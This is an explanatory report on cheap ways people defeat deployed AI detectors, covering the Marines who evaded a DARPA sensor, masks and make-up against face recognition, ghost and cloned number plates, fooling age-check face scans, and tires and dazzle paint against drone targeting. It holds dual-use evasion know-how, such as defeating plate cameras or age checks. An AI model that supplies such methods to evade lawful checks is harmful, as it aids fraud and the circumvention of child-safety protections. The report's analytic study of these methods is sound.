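# Cheap Behavioral Countermeasures That People Use to Defeat Deployed AI Systems

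## What is a cheap countermeasure, and what does it exploit?

A cheap countermeasure is a change in behavior, appearance, wording or timing that makes an AI system fail and takes little money, skill or knowledge of the system. People have tried them on cameras that recognize faces, sensors that pick out military targets, filters that remove social media posts and software that monitors exams. The evader is the person who uses the countermeasure, whatever their motive, and the operator is the organization that runs the system and acts on its output.

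Cheap countermeasures differ from engineered attacks, in which an optimization procedure computes an input that will make a model fail. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counted more than 11,000 papers on attacks against machine learning between 2021 and July 2024. Records of improvised tricks are much more scattered, and one of the best known is a story about Marines and a cardboard box.

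The story comes from Squad X, a program at DARPA, the US military's research agency. The program gave infantry squads autonomous vehicles and sensors to warn them of threats, according to DARPA's *Squad X Improves Situational Awareness, Coordination for Dismounted Units* (2018). Part of the work was a sensor to detect people approaching a squad. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger and Pentagon official, describes a test of it in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), based on the account of Phil Root, who managed the program. According to Task & Purpose's retelling, *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a squad of Marines spent six days walking in front of the sensor to supply training data. On the seventh day, Root made the exercise a game that any Marine could win by reaching the robot and touching it undetected.

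The system detected none of the eight Marines who tried to approach it. Two somersaulted for 300 meters. Two more hid under a cardboard box, and Root could hear them giggling. Another stripped a fir tree and "walked like a fir tree", according to the book passage quoted in HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick*. Press accounts do not describe how the other three approached.

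This anecdote comes from a single source, Scharre's book, and its details have already changed a little in the retelling. A profile of Scharre by WashU, his old university, has the Marines somersaulting for 300 yards. None of the retellings gives a detection rate for people who simply walked up to the robot, so they don't show how much of the failure came from the tricks and how much from a weak prototype. In Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023), a DARPA spokesperson said that this was an early prototype test and that detection in the next experiment "exceeded expectations in a far more challenging environment", but gave no figures. The failure is still simple enough to analyze.

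### How a detector reaches a decision

In a detector of this kind, a sensor such as a camera first records a signal. A model then reduces the signal to features, which are measurable patterns such as an outline, a posture or a way of moving. Modern systems learn from examples which patterns matter. The model combines the features into a score, which is higher the more the case resembles examples of what the operator wants to find. If the score reaches a threshold set by the operator, the system flags the case, meaning it decides that the case needs action. That action might be warning a squad, removing a post or referring the case to a human reviewer.

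The system gives each case *x* a score *s(x)* and flags the case when *s(x)* ≥ *t*, where *t* is the threshold. A miss occurs when a person is there but *s(x)* < *t*, and a false alarm occurs when nobody is there but *s(x)* ≥ *t*.

Lowering a detector's threshold reduces missed detections but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Suppose a walking Marine scores 0.9, a somersaulting Marine 0.3 and a stray dog 0.4, and the threshold is 0.5. Lowering it to 0.25 would catch the somersaulting Marine, but would also trigger an alarm for every such dog. No threshold can catch that Marine without flagging the dog, because the model gives the dog a higher score. Only a better model or a different sensor can fix that. Where real cases are rare, even a low false alarm rate can mean that most flags are wrong.

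DARPA cared about people approaching a squad, but the model's score measured resemblance to data from six days of people walking. That resemblance was a proxy, a measurable feature that a system relies on in place of what its operator cares about. A cheap countermeasure removes the proxy while the person still approaches.

Amazon's warehouses use a simpler proxy, a worker's "rate", which is the number of tasks they complete per hour. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) is an ethnography of these workers based on 16 interviews and long observation of their online forums. Forum members put the standard for a newly hired picker, who fetches items from the shelves, at a little over 200 units an hour, and at 420 in peak season. Managers presumably care about useful work in general, but the tracking system mostly counts scans, so a worker who prepares batches of orders gets no automatic rate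 for it. One worker who moved to carrying totes found that managers typed that work into the computer by hand.

Operators use proxies because they can seldom measure what they care about directly, and a proxy can work well as long as nobody has a reason to manipulate it. The legal scholars Bambauer and Zarsky, quoted in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), therefore ask whether a set of proxies that seems better than other ways of deciding "can become inferior under conditions of gaming". Measuring accuracy on cases where nobody is gaming the system does not answer that question.

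### Why unfamiliar cases cause failures

Business Insider quotes Scharre as explaining that the Marines succeeded because the AI "had been trained to detect humans walking". This problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the cases it is used on. In the Marines' game, the people and the sensor were apparently the same as in the previous six days, and only the people's behavior had changed.

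*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) measured a comparable shift in models much larger than the prototype, which had only six days of data. People and AI models saw images of 51 kinds of object, rendered from 3D models both upright and in odd rotations against an empty background. They chose between two names for each image, so guessing would score 50%. With the objects upright, four of five image-recognition networks made no mistakes and the fifth made one. With the objects rotated, the best of the five scored 70.1%, while people with unlimited time scored 98.9%.

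That comparison somewhat understates the networks' accuracy, since the researchers picked nearly half of the rotated images because another network had failed on them. On the remaining rotated images, the best network still reached only 82%, against nearly 100% for people. But Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model that handles both text and images, scored 97.7% on the rotated objects, so a change that makes one model fail can have little effect on another. People also became brittle when they saw the image for only 40 or 150 milliseconds.

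Unlike anyone in that experiment, an evader chooses poses from moment to moment to get past a guard, and can keep trying variations until one works. Scharre made the same point about weapons in an interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, saying that even if systems do well in testing, "we don't know what the enemy is going to do".

### Four routes past a detector

In *A Tack in the Shoe and Taking Off the Shoe* (2009), written before most of today's systems existed, the sociologist Gary Marx lists twelve ways people neutralize surveillance. The title refers to people who tried to beat a lie detector by stepping on a tack hidden in a shoe, and to examiners who responded by having them take their shoes off. Some of the twelve moves, such as contesting a result afterwards, don't interfere with detection itself. Those that do fall roughly into four routes.

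An evader can hide the signal. The Marines under the box did this by covering themselves. The somersaulting pair stayed in plain view but removed the upright, walking shape that the model relied on. In both cases the score stayed low and the system missed them. The operator's natural remedy is more varied training data, which helps with the tricks that someone thought to include.

Imitation goes further by supplying the features of something harmless. The fir tree is an example, though it also hid most of the man behind it. Marx calls this masking, and gives the example of an employee who uses a colleague's ID and password. More data alone may not help much in such a case, because the signal is genuine but identifies the wrong person.

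Some evaders want false alarms. They flood the system, or provoke it repeatedly, until the operator has more flags than staff can handle and either stops responding or raises the threshold and accepts more misses. Marx mentions protesters at a Republican meeting in New York who sent thousands of text messages, more than the police could respond to at once. NIST makes a related distinction between integrity violations, which force a model into wrong predictions that suit the attacker, and availability breakdowns, which deny other people timely and reliable use of the system. Flooding is closer to an availability breakdown, and it can succeed even when each flag is easy to dismiss.

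Finally, an evader can choose a place, time or channel that the system does not cover. Marx's example is a person who picks an employer that does not monitor electronic communication. The model makes no error here because the case never reaches it, so a more accurate model would not help. An operator who wants to close the gap has to extend the surveillance.

### What an evader is free to change

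The four routes describe what evaders do to a detector. Evaders also differ in how much freedom they have, and the most useful classification of that freedom is still the one by Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Criticizing their own field, they counted well over fifty papers on defending models that assumed roughly the same attacker, one who receives a random input and may alter it only slightly. They asked what real system faced such an attacker. To answer, they needed a threat model, meaning a statement of who may try to defeat a system, what they want, what they know and what they are able to do. Their five classes range from the tightest limits on the attacker to none.

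| Class | What the attacker may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Alter a given input so slightly that no human could detect the change | No compelling case found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Alter a given input in any way that keeps its content | A pirate crops a pay-per-view boxing match to get it past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Present any input that a human would take for real | A banned visitor wears a disguise past face-matching cameras and security guards |
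| Content-constrained input | Present any input that carries a required payload | A spammer composes any email that delivers the advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Present anything at all | A thief tries to get into a stolen phone that unlocks by face |

Most evasion in the field belongs in the lower rows because evaders usually choose their own starting point and need to preserve only a function. A spammer writes the message from scratch, and a Marine decides how to cross the traffic circle, so neither has to modify a random example. The spammer needs people to be able to read the advertisement, and the Marine needs to arrive.

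The other reason is that the human audience is often missing or on the evader's side. Viewers of a pirated boxing match willingly accept a cropped picture. In the Marines' game, no sentry's judgment counted, so the pair in the box could giggle all the way in, and their attack was unconstrained under this classification. If an alert guard had stood next to the sensor, the same Marines would have needed a non-suspicious method, and a moving cardboard box is suspicious. An operator who removes the last human observer therefore gives evaders more options, even if the model stays the same.

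Gilmer and colleagues argue that an evader who cannot manage a subtle trick will use a crude one, such as knocking over a stop sign, which anyone can do. They grant that a less visible trick is easier to deny and may go unnoticed for longer. They also collected pictures from users of "Not Hotdog", a phone app that sorts photographs into hot dogs and everything else. People with no apparent expertise had fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume.

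Protection against the attacks in the top row of the table does not extend to those in the other rows. Gilmer and colleagues took the best available defense for a standard set of handwritten digits, which had withstood many attacks using tiny changes, and drew a straight line at a random angle across the images. The median number of tries before the model made an error was six. Handwritten digits are a toy problem, and the result is from 2018. NIST still describes evasion as modifying a sample into one that is similar to the original, for instance by some measure of distance. That description is too narrow to cover a man inside a fir tree, because he looks very different from the original by any such measure.

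### Who evades, and why

Soldiers evade sensors to stay alive, and they may have to do so more often. Scharre (2023), in *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from the same book, expects AI to make military forces harder to hide, "placing a premium on camouflage, deception, and decoys". Warehouse workers want to protect their jobs, since a low rate can lead to discipline or dismissal. Spammers and pirates want money. Some people try to get intimate pictures of others past a filter to humiliate them, and some want to attend a protest without a camera identifying them.

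This report calls all of them countermeasures because the usual vocabulary favors one side. Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial for Good?*, read 91 papers on attacks and defenses from NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 88 papers that included a statement of social impact, 38 assumed that attackers are bad and defenders good, eight rejected that assumption, and 42 gave no clear view. The conference had only just begun to require these statements, and most mainly repeated the paper's conclusions, so the count reflects writing habits as much as considered opinion. It still suggests that researchers in the field seldom asked whose systems they were protecting.

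In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) argue, using facial recognition as their example, that operators can turn defenses against evasion into tools for suppressing dissent. In a filter for intimate pictures, the same kind of defense protects the person in the picture. Marx notes that both evasion and surveillance sometimes break moral or legal rules.

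People who evade a system sometimes want the same outcome as its operator. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* describes its researchers' concern that publishing the workers' tricks might lead Amazon to block them. They decided this was unlikely because most of the tricks they had heard about helped keep productivity rates high, which management wanted.

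## Can masks, make-up and covers defeat cameras that read faces and number plates?

The sensor that the Marines defeated only had to detect an approaching person. A face recognition system has to identify the person, and a roadside camera has to identify the vehicle. Both depend on a small part of the image, the face or the number plate, which people have tried to cover, alter or replace with someone else's.

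### How a camera matches a face

Face recognition takes three steps. A detector searches the image for anything that resembles a face and marks its position. A second model then turns the face into a template, a list of numbers that describes it. Templates typically hold 512, 1,024 or 2,048 numbers, according to *CV Dazzle*, the artist Adam Harvey's page about his camouflage against face recognition. Finally, the system compares the new template with one made earlier from a photograph of a known person.

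Developers train the template model to produce similar numbers for two photographs of the same person and dissimilar numbers for photographs of different people. A common measure of similarity between templates *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them, *s(a, b)* = *a·b* / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖). It equals 1 when the templates point in the same direction and falls as the angle grows. The system reports a match when *s* ≥ *t*, where *t* is the operator's threshold.

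A passport gate compares a traveler's face with the photograph on file, while a police search compares one face with a gallery of many. In both, a false non-match means that two photographs of the same person scored too low to match, and a false match means that photographs of two different people scored high enough to match. A false non-match delays an honest traveler at the gate but helps an evader in a police search.

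The size of the gallery also affects whether a mask works. If the threshold lets through one impostor in 100,000, a search of 12 million faces would return about 120 wrong people on average. An operator searching at that scale needs a much stricter threshold, which makes the system more likely to miss a face whose score has dropped because of a mask.

Different countermeasures interfere at different points:

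| Step | Countermeasure | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Umbrella, reflective number plate | The image holds nothing readable |
| Detection | Make-up designed against the detector | The system finds no face, so the later steps never run |
| Template | Face mask | The system finds a face, but the numbers describe less of it |
| Decision | Borrowed face, copied number plate | The system reads correctly and acts on the wrong person or vehicle |

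### Masks in NIST's tests

The pandemic prompted NIST to test face recognition on masked faces. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, ran 89 algorithms that developers had submitted before the pandemic on 6.2 million photographs of a million people, taken from US immigration applications and border crossings. They digitally added masks to the border photographs and left the application photographs unmasked, to imitate a masked traveler whose passport photo shows the whole face. They set each algorithm's threshold to accept no more than one impostor in 100,000.

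Without masks, the best algorithms failed to match about 0.3% of genuine pairs. With the largest mask, which covered about 70% of the face, the best algorithms failed on about 5%. Some algorithms with error rates under 1% on bare faces failed on 20% to 50% of masked ones. For the median algorithm, a mask reaching nearly to the eyes multiplied the error rate by about 36, and one that left the whole nose exposed multiplied it by about 10. Wide masks caused about twice as many errors as rounder ones. Most algorithms also made more errors with black masks than with light blue ones, for reasons NIST could not explain.

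In November, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) added 65 algorithms submitted since mid-March. NIST did not know which developers had adapted their software to masks, but some clearly had. The median error rate on masked faces was about 25% lower than before the pandemic, and a few developers cut theirs by as much as a factor of ten. Slides from NIST (2020) show one error rate falling from 43% to 5% by July. The best algorithms still failed on 2.4% to 5% of masked faces, roughly the error rate of the best algorithms on bare faces three years earlier, in mid-2017.

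The November test also compared pairs of photographs in which both faces were masked, as when an airport photographs a masked passenger at check-in and again at the gate. Most algorithms then gave 10 to 100 times as many false matches at the same threshold, probably because two masked strangers have less visible face to tell them apart. An operator who fills a gallery with masked faces would therefore flag many more innocent people unless the software allows for masks. Two algorithms, from the companies Idemia and Pensees, kept their false match rates roughly constant.

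NIST's masks were digital, plain in color and fitted neatly to each face. The tests left out real masks, the effect of a dark mask on a camera's exposure, patterned masks advertised as defeating face recognition, and glasses other than those some people already wore in their photographs. Most important for evasion, the people photographed were cooperating and mostly looking at the camera, and the tests covered only one-to-one comparison. Someone walking past a street camera with their head turned is harder to match, so the figures probably understate how well masks prevent recognition in public.

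Even so, a mask is a weak disguise against a good algorithm, which may still recognize the wearer 95% of the time. Against a poor algorithm, the same mask may work about half the time, and it may keep working. Ngan and colleagues warned that a second attempt may not help a masked traveler if the algorithm fails systematically. That consistency would help someone trying to evade recognition.

Algorithms have since become much better at recognizing masked faces. NIST had tested 263 of them on masked faces by December 2023. *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, a summary of the results by the vendor Neurotechnology, gives the best error rates as 0.60% on masked faces and 0.13% on bare ones, at a threshold ten times stricter than in 2020.

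| NIST results | Impostors let through | Best error rate, bare faces | Best error rate, masked faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020, algorithms from before the pandemic | 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | about 5% |
| November 2020, all algorithms to date | 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% to 0.5% | 2.4% to 5% |
| December 2023 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.13% | 0.60% |

A mask still multiplied the best error rate by more than four, but of a very small number.

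The choice of algorithm can matter more than the mask. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that NIST's one-to-one results of March 2026 cover more than 350 algorithms. The algorithm ranked 112th on pairs of border photographs failed on 1.08% of them, without any masks. The best algorithm of 2023 had a lower failure rate on masked faces at the same threshold, although the sets of photographs differ. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its software led most of NIST's scenarios for searching a gallery, including one with 12 million identities, and made over 40% fewer errors on border photographs than its 2025 entry. The company gave no figure for masks.

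### Make-up designed for one detector

In 2010, as a master's student at New York University, Harvey instead created CV Dazzle, a style of make-up and hair that prevents the detector from finding a face. The name comes from dazzle camouflage, the bold patterns that navies painted on ships in the First World War to make the ships' size and direction hard to judge.

Harvey designed the make-up to defeat Viola-Jones, a face detector that anyone could download and that much of the security industry then used. It checks each region of an image in 20 to 25 stages for the light and dark areas that faces usually have, such as the shadows around the eyes. The make-up rearranged those areas. To learn which features triggered the detector, Harvey ran a genetic algorithm, a search procedure that repeatedly varies its best candidates, until it produced the faces that the detector recognized most readily.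 Designing the look took technical skill and a copy of the detector, although wearing it took only make-up and a hairstyle.

Harvey tested five make-up looks, each against four versions of the detector, and the make-up blocked detection in 19 of the 20 cases. The tests used single still photographs, posed and lit much like passport portraits, and Harvey warns that overhead or more direct light would change the outcome. The tests do not show how often a detector would miss the same person walking along a street.

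Security companies dropped the Viola-Jones face detector between about 2013 and 2016, and face recognition systems now find faces with convolutional neural networks, which learn their own features from examples. Since 2016, Harvey has advised against using the first five CV Dazzle looks. He writes that, as with other camouflage, "there is a window of opportunity", which has closed for these looks. People who report that CV Dazzle doesn't work have most likely tried an old pattern on a new detector. In 2020 Harvey designed two more looks against the neural networks, but his table of results covers only the first five.

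Harvey also insists that his original designs attacked detection, not recognition, two steps that journalists often confuse. His 2010 thesis description promised to prevent "face detection, tracking and recognition", but the designs were meant to do this by blocking detection, on which the other two depend. A pattern designed for an old detector gives little help if a newer one finds the wearer's face. The wearer would need to know which detector a camera uses, and people seldom do.

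Harvey wanted his looks to defeat the software but stay visible to people. They are striking enough that a police officer watching the same scene could pick out the wearer at once.

### Masks and umbrellas in Hong Kong

Harvey's page discourages masks because some cities outlaw them. Hong Kong did so in October 2019. Since June, protesters against a bill to allow extradition to mainland China had worn masks, goggles and helmets and opened umbrellas to block the view of cameras. In August a crowd cut down several of the city's new "smart" lampposts, which they suspected of carrying face recognition, though the government denied it.

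It is unknown how well any of this worked against software, because the police did not disclose at the time whether they were running face recognition on footage of the protests. Masks and goggles also gave some protection against tear gas, and they hid people from officers, employers and anyone else looking through photographs. A mask, goggles and an umbrella together leave very little of the face for software to analyse. NIST's tests come closest to measuring the effect, but they did not include goggles, which cover the part of the face that a mask leaves visible.

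The Hong Kong government responded on October 5, 2019, by banning face coverings at public assemblies under a colonial-era emergency law, with penalties of up to a year in prison and a fine of HK$25,000. The High Court ruled the ban unconstitutional in November, the Court of Appeal restored part of it in April 2020, and the Court of Final Appeal upheld it in full that December.

A ban like this lets the operator use the countermeasure as evidence. The camera may fail to identify someone in a mask, but any officer can see the mask and arrest the wearer for it. By the end of July 2020, however, Hong Kong required masks in all public places because of the pandemic, so a covered face no longer distinguished a protester from anyone else.

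### Number plates

Roadside cameras identify vehicles by their number plates, which are easier to read than faces. In automatic number plate recognition (ANPR), a camera photographs a plate, and software reads the characters and looks them up in a database. The Department for Transport's *Crackdown on illegal number plates with new government funded roads policing team* describes several ways British drivers avoid this. Some remove their plates. Others use "ghost plates", which have a transparent film that keeps cameras from reading them, or cloned plates, which carry a registration copied from someone else's vehicle.

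A ghost plate shows the correct registration and looks normal to a passing police officer (Richman, 2026, *New Traffic Cameras Can Detect 'Ghost Plates' Designed To Escape The Law*), which makes it a non-suspicious input in the classification by Gilmer and colleagues. CV Dazzle also defeats the software, but people notice it. Ghost plates need no skill, since drivers can buy them. More than 30,000 businesses are registered to supply plates in the UK, and a BBC investigation that Richman cites found some of them openly offering ghost plates without asking for identification.

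Nobody knows how many vehicles on the road carry plates that defeat cameras. In a December 2025 report, a cross-party group of MPs and peers estimated that as many as one in fifteen vehicles may have modified, non-compliant plates, according to the RAC's *Parliamentary group uncovers widespread number plate illegality, putting national security at risk*. That is an upper estimate, and it includes plates that cameras can still read. The national system makes about 90 million reads a day from more than 18,000 cameras, according to Road Safety GB's *“Explosive” report lays bare the threat posed by ghost plates* (2025), though Richman puts the number of cameras at over 14,000. The number of reads is little help in estimating misses, because it excludes plates that no camera can read.

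Camera makers have begun trying to detect ghost plates. Richman describes a camera from the company MAV Systems that analyzes both infrared and color images of each plate. Presumably the system flags a plate that is clear in one image and unreadable in the other. In some busy areas, police trials have flagged between a few hundred and a few thousand ghost plates a day, and some trials have run for nearly two years. Richman takes this as a sign that the system works. The counts suggest that ghost plates are common, but estimating the system's miss rate and false alarm rate would also require the total traffic and a manual check of a sample.

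Better cameras do much less against cloned plates, because the software reads the characters correctly and the system sends the penalty to the wrong person. Reports of suspected cloning to the UK's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency rose from 7,430 in 2021 to 11,395 in 2025, according to *Crackdown on illegal number plates* by BVRLA, the trade body for vehicle rental and leasing. Some of the rise may reflect better reporting. Victims receive parking, speeding and clean air charges for journeys they never made, which is a particular burden for companies with large fleets. The plate makers' trade body, BNMA (2026), told a consultation that criminals also use expired plates, often from vehicles about to be scrapped.

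For operators, the main problem is lost revenue. The parliamentary group warned of a significant loss of public funds, since a driver with an unreadable plate avoids speeding fines, parking penalties and clean air charges. New York is also vulnerable because its toll crossings, which no longer have collectors, and its congestion charge, in force since January 2025, rely on electronic tags and plate images. A driver with no tag and an unreadable plate can cross without paying. State lawmakers raised the fines for obscured plates in 2024.

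In Britain, drivers can be fined up to £1,000 for an incorrectly displayed plate. In January 2026 the government opened a consultation on stiffer penalties for altered or false plates (Moran, 2026, *New powers and penalties to tackle ‘ghost’ plates*). In September it funded a National Roads Policing Coordination Centre to share intelligence between police forces. Police are also trying out goggles that let officers spot plates that cameras cannot read. They also want stricter control of the businesses that sell plates, which would affect drivers whom no camera catches.

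### Age checks by face

Checking age by face is an easier task than face recognition because the model only estimates an age from the user's appearance, without comparing the user with anyone. The service lets the user in if the estimate is high enough. The model will sometimes estimate that a tall or mature-looking 15-year-old is an adult, so some minors get through without any countermeasure.

In July 2025 the UK's Online Safety Act began to require age checks for pornography and some other material. The chat platform Discord let British users prove their age with a face scan or an identity document. Within days, users reported that the face scan had accepted the face of a video game character on a screen, and the magazine PC Gamer got through the same way. The scan used an adult-looking face that moved when asked as a proxy for a live adult, and a game character's face can look adult and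 move too.

Testers call showing a camera an artificial face a presentation attack, and vendors can train and test their systems against it. The reports describe one check in one month and give no number of failed attempts, so they show that the trick was possible but not how often it worked.

Children can pass an age check by using someone else's face. If an older brother sits in front of the camera, the model estimates his age correctly and the service admits his 14-year-old sister. A child can also use an account that a parent has already verified. A more accurate model would not stop either child, because the age estimates were already correct. An operator could repeat the check at random moments or require a face scan at every login, but it would then collect far more images of everyone's faces, including adults'. Other users avoid the check by connecting through a virtual private network,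 or VPN, which makes them appear to be in another country. VPN apps rose to the top of the UK's download charts when the checks began, though many of the new users were probably adults who did not want to hand over a face scan.

Australia made the problem much larger in December 2025, when it began requiring major social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. Platforms can be fined, but children and their parents cannot. The regulator, eSafety, said in January 2026 that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Like the ghost plate figures, this number covers only what was flagged. It does not show how many children kept an account or opened a new one, or whether they used a disguise, a relative's face or a false date of birth on a platform that never checked. Better detection of fake faces would stop only the children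 who used a disguise.

### What researchers have measured

Only masks have been measured in large, controlled tests, and those tests covered cooperative people with digitally added masks. CV Dazzle's own designer ran a small test of it, against a detector that the industry has since abandoned. For number plates there are estimates and counts of flags, but no published miss rate. The Hong Kong umbrellas and the video game faces used on Discord are known only from reports. These show that people used both tricks and that the Discord one worked at least a few times, but they give no basis for a success rate.

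## Do decoys, paint and camouflage defeat machine targeting?

Armies built dummy tanks and hid guns under nets long before computers could recognize either. Machine vision now helps find targets, so a decoy or a coat of paint may have to mislead a model, a person or both, depending on which of them carries out each step of an attack.

### Who finds the target and who approves the strike

Ukraine uses "middle strike" drones to attack Russian supply routes up to about 200 kilometers behind the front. *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) gives the Ukrainian defense ministry's account of how they work. An operator flies the drone to a chosen area, where an onboard computer takes over. Russian jamming often disrupts satellite navigation there, so the computer finds the drone's position by comparing camera images of roads and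 rivers with stored satellite pictures. It then searches the video for military equipment (detection), identifies the type of vehicle (classification) and steers the final dive (terminal guidance).

A person usually still approves the strike. In *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (Altman, 2026), an officer of the Azov corps, which developed the campaign, said that the drones can find, identify and hit a target without an operator, but that the corps leaves the decision to a person. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defense innovation platform, said that a human always authorizes strikes (*Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI*, Euromaidan Press, 2026). However, one operator can supervise several drones and may have little time for each decision.

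Reconnaissance for artillery and missiles involves more people. *Like Moths to a False Flame* (Dolan, 2025) describes the sequence that US Army trainers copy from Russian and Chinese doctrine. Receivers pick up radio signals from a likely target, a drone goes to look at it, and a targeting cell passes the location to the guns. The drone stays only long enough to confirm the target, then moves on to the next.

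| Step | Who or what does it | What a countermeasure must do |
|---|---|---|
| Search along a road | Model on the drone, sometimes with an operator watching | Keep the score below the threshold |
| Approval of the strike | Usually a person looking at video | Make a real target look harmless, or a false one look real |
| Final dive | Model on the drone | Make the model lose the target |
| Confirmation for artillery | Drone crew and analysts | Pass a short look from a distance |

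A painted truck that a model overlooks is safe only if no person is watching the video. A wooden decoy missile launcher has to fool whoever approves the strike, and also the model if one selects the targets.

### Car tires on bombers

In August 2023, satellite pictures showed Russian bombers with car tires laid across their wings. The tires were most likely meant to defeat image matching, in which a missile or drone compares its camera view with a stored picture of the target. Tires change how a wing looks from above, so the two pictures may no longer match. Some observers first thought the tires were physical protection against small drones.

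In 2024 Michael Foster, chief data officer of US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, said that the "presumed point" of the tires was to defeat AI that looked for bombers (DefenseScoop, *Why Centcom wants ‘self-service’ computer vision for warfighters*). That September the command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told an audience at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that with tires on the wings "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

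In the transcript of CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, Moore calls the tires a classic unclassified example and mentions neither Russia nor any test, though press reports have treated her remark as confirmation of what Russia was doing. Her remark makes it more plausible that tires can confuse a model, but it isn't evidence that they ever protected a bomber.

Moore worried most about how long it takes to respond. If retraining a model takes six months, she said, the enemy can replace the tires with something else the next day and break the model again. Central Command wanted tools that would let its own analysts build a new model in seven days or less.

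Suppose an evader changes disguise every *T* days and the operator needs *r* days to collect pictures and retrain. Each disguise works until the operator has retrained, so the evader is protected for a fraction min(1, *r*/*T*) of the time. If the disguise changes every 30 days, the evader is always protected against an operator who needs six months, but only about a quarter of the time against one who needs seven days. Gregory Allen, who chaired the event, cited a colleague's view that Russian tactics change every week. At that pace, even an operator who retrains in seven days would always be one disguise behind. The calculation assumes that each disguise works at first and that training on old disguises doesn't help with new ones. The second assumption is probably too pessimistic for the operator.

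The tires faced a harsher test on June 1, 2025, when Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from trucks it had smuggled close to Russian air bases. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, while US officials estimated that about 20 were hit and about ten of those were destroyed. Ukrainian footage shows drones diving onto aircraft that still had tires on their wings.

People steered the drones by video over Russian mobile phone networks, and a pilot watching the video can easily recognize a bomber covered in tires. The strikes therefore don't show that the tires failed against image matching. Ukraine's security service said AI would take over if a drone lost its signal, but it did not publish how often that happened.

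### Striped trucks

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks with vivid white patterns began to appear on social media. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two designs on heavy Ural and KAMAZ trucks, one with zebra-like stripes and one with leaf-like swirls. Both covered most of the outside of the truck, including the wheels.

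Russian bloggers said that the paint was a response to the Hornet, a US-made attack drone that Ukrainian units had modified to fly much farther than its original range of 50 kilometers. One blogger described Hornets flying along Russian-held roads at about 200 meters and attacking so quietly that drivers seldom had time to react, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026).

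The people painting the trucks probably knew little about the system they were trying to fool. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) notes that the manufacturer does not publish even the Hornet's general specifications. Russian forces captured and took apart a Hornet but did not get the software that makes it work, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*. The painters could test patterns on other models, but presumably not on the one used against their trucks. Harvey, by contrast, designed the CV Dazzle make-up against a detector that anyone could download.

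The paint could work because of distribution shift. The Russian trucks in a model's training pictures mostly share the same dull green paint and markings, so the model may rely on those as well as on shape. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said that dazzle paint makes trucks "no longer look, to the AI classifier, like the images it was trained on". The model may then fail to detect the truck, so the drone flies past it.

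Newdick suggests that the painters mainly want to avoid detection while a drone is searching by itself. Once a person looks at the video, the paint is a disadvantage, because a striped truck is far easier to notice than a green one. The pattern also identifies the owner, and since nothing else on those roads looks like it, Ukraine could train drones to hunt for it.

Humphreys expects any one pattern to have "a brief shelf life", according to *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), a page from his research group, the Radionavigation Laboratory. Ukraine would need to retrain its model on thousands of pictures of painted trucks, but Russia could then change the paint and start the cycle again. In *Zebra Trucks*, a report for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, Chapple found that AI experts expected the same.

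How quickly a new paint pattern stops working depends on how quickly Ukraine can get pictures of it. Ukrainian drones film the roads every day, and developers can also generate artificial pictures of trucks in many patterns. A model trained on enough different patterns may learn to ignore paint and rely on shape, so new patterns would not fool it. Newdick doubts that this would be easy, because the number of possible patterns is unlimited.

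Retraining can also cause false alarms. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, warns in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) that a model overtrained on one pattern may flag things that resemble it, such as the logo on a civilian vehicle. Lowering the detection threshold to catch striped trucks would also produce more false alarms. On a road that civilians also use, a false alarm can kill someone if the person approving the strike doesn't notice the mistake.

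Other sensors could make the paint irrelevant. Marijan says thermal cameras register heat from the engine and body, which stripes don't change. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, says much depends on how a drone combines its ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint reduces the heat a truck gives off (RUSI, *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*, 2026).

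Nobody has published a measured effect for the stripes. One of the Russian bloggers who reported the stripes thought they were unlikely to affect modern algorithms. In UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026), Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said the paint would not protect the trucks at all. The Azov officer told Altman on June 9 that no Russian countermeasure was yet effective. Both Ukrainian officers had reason to discourage the practice, and neither gave figures.

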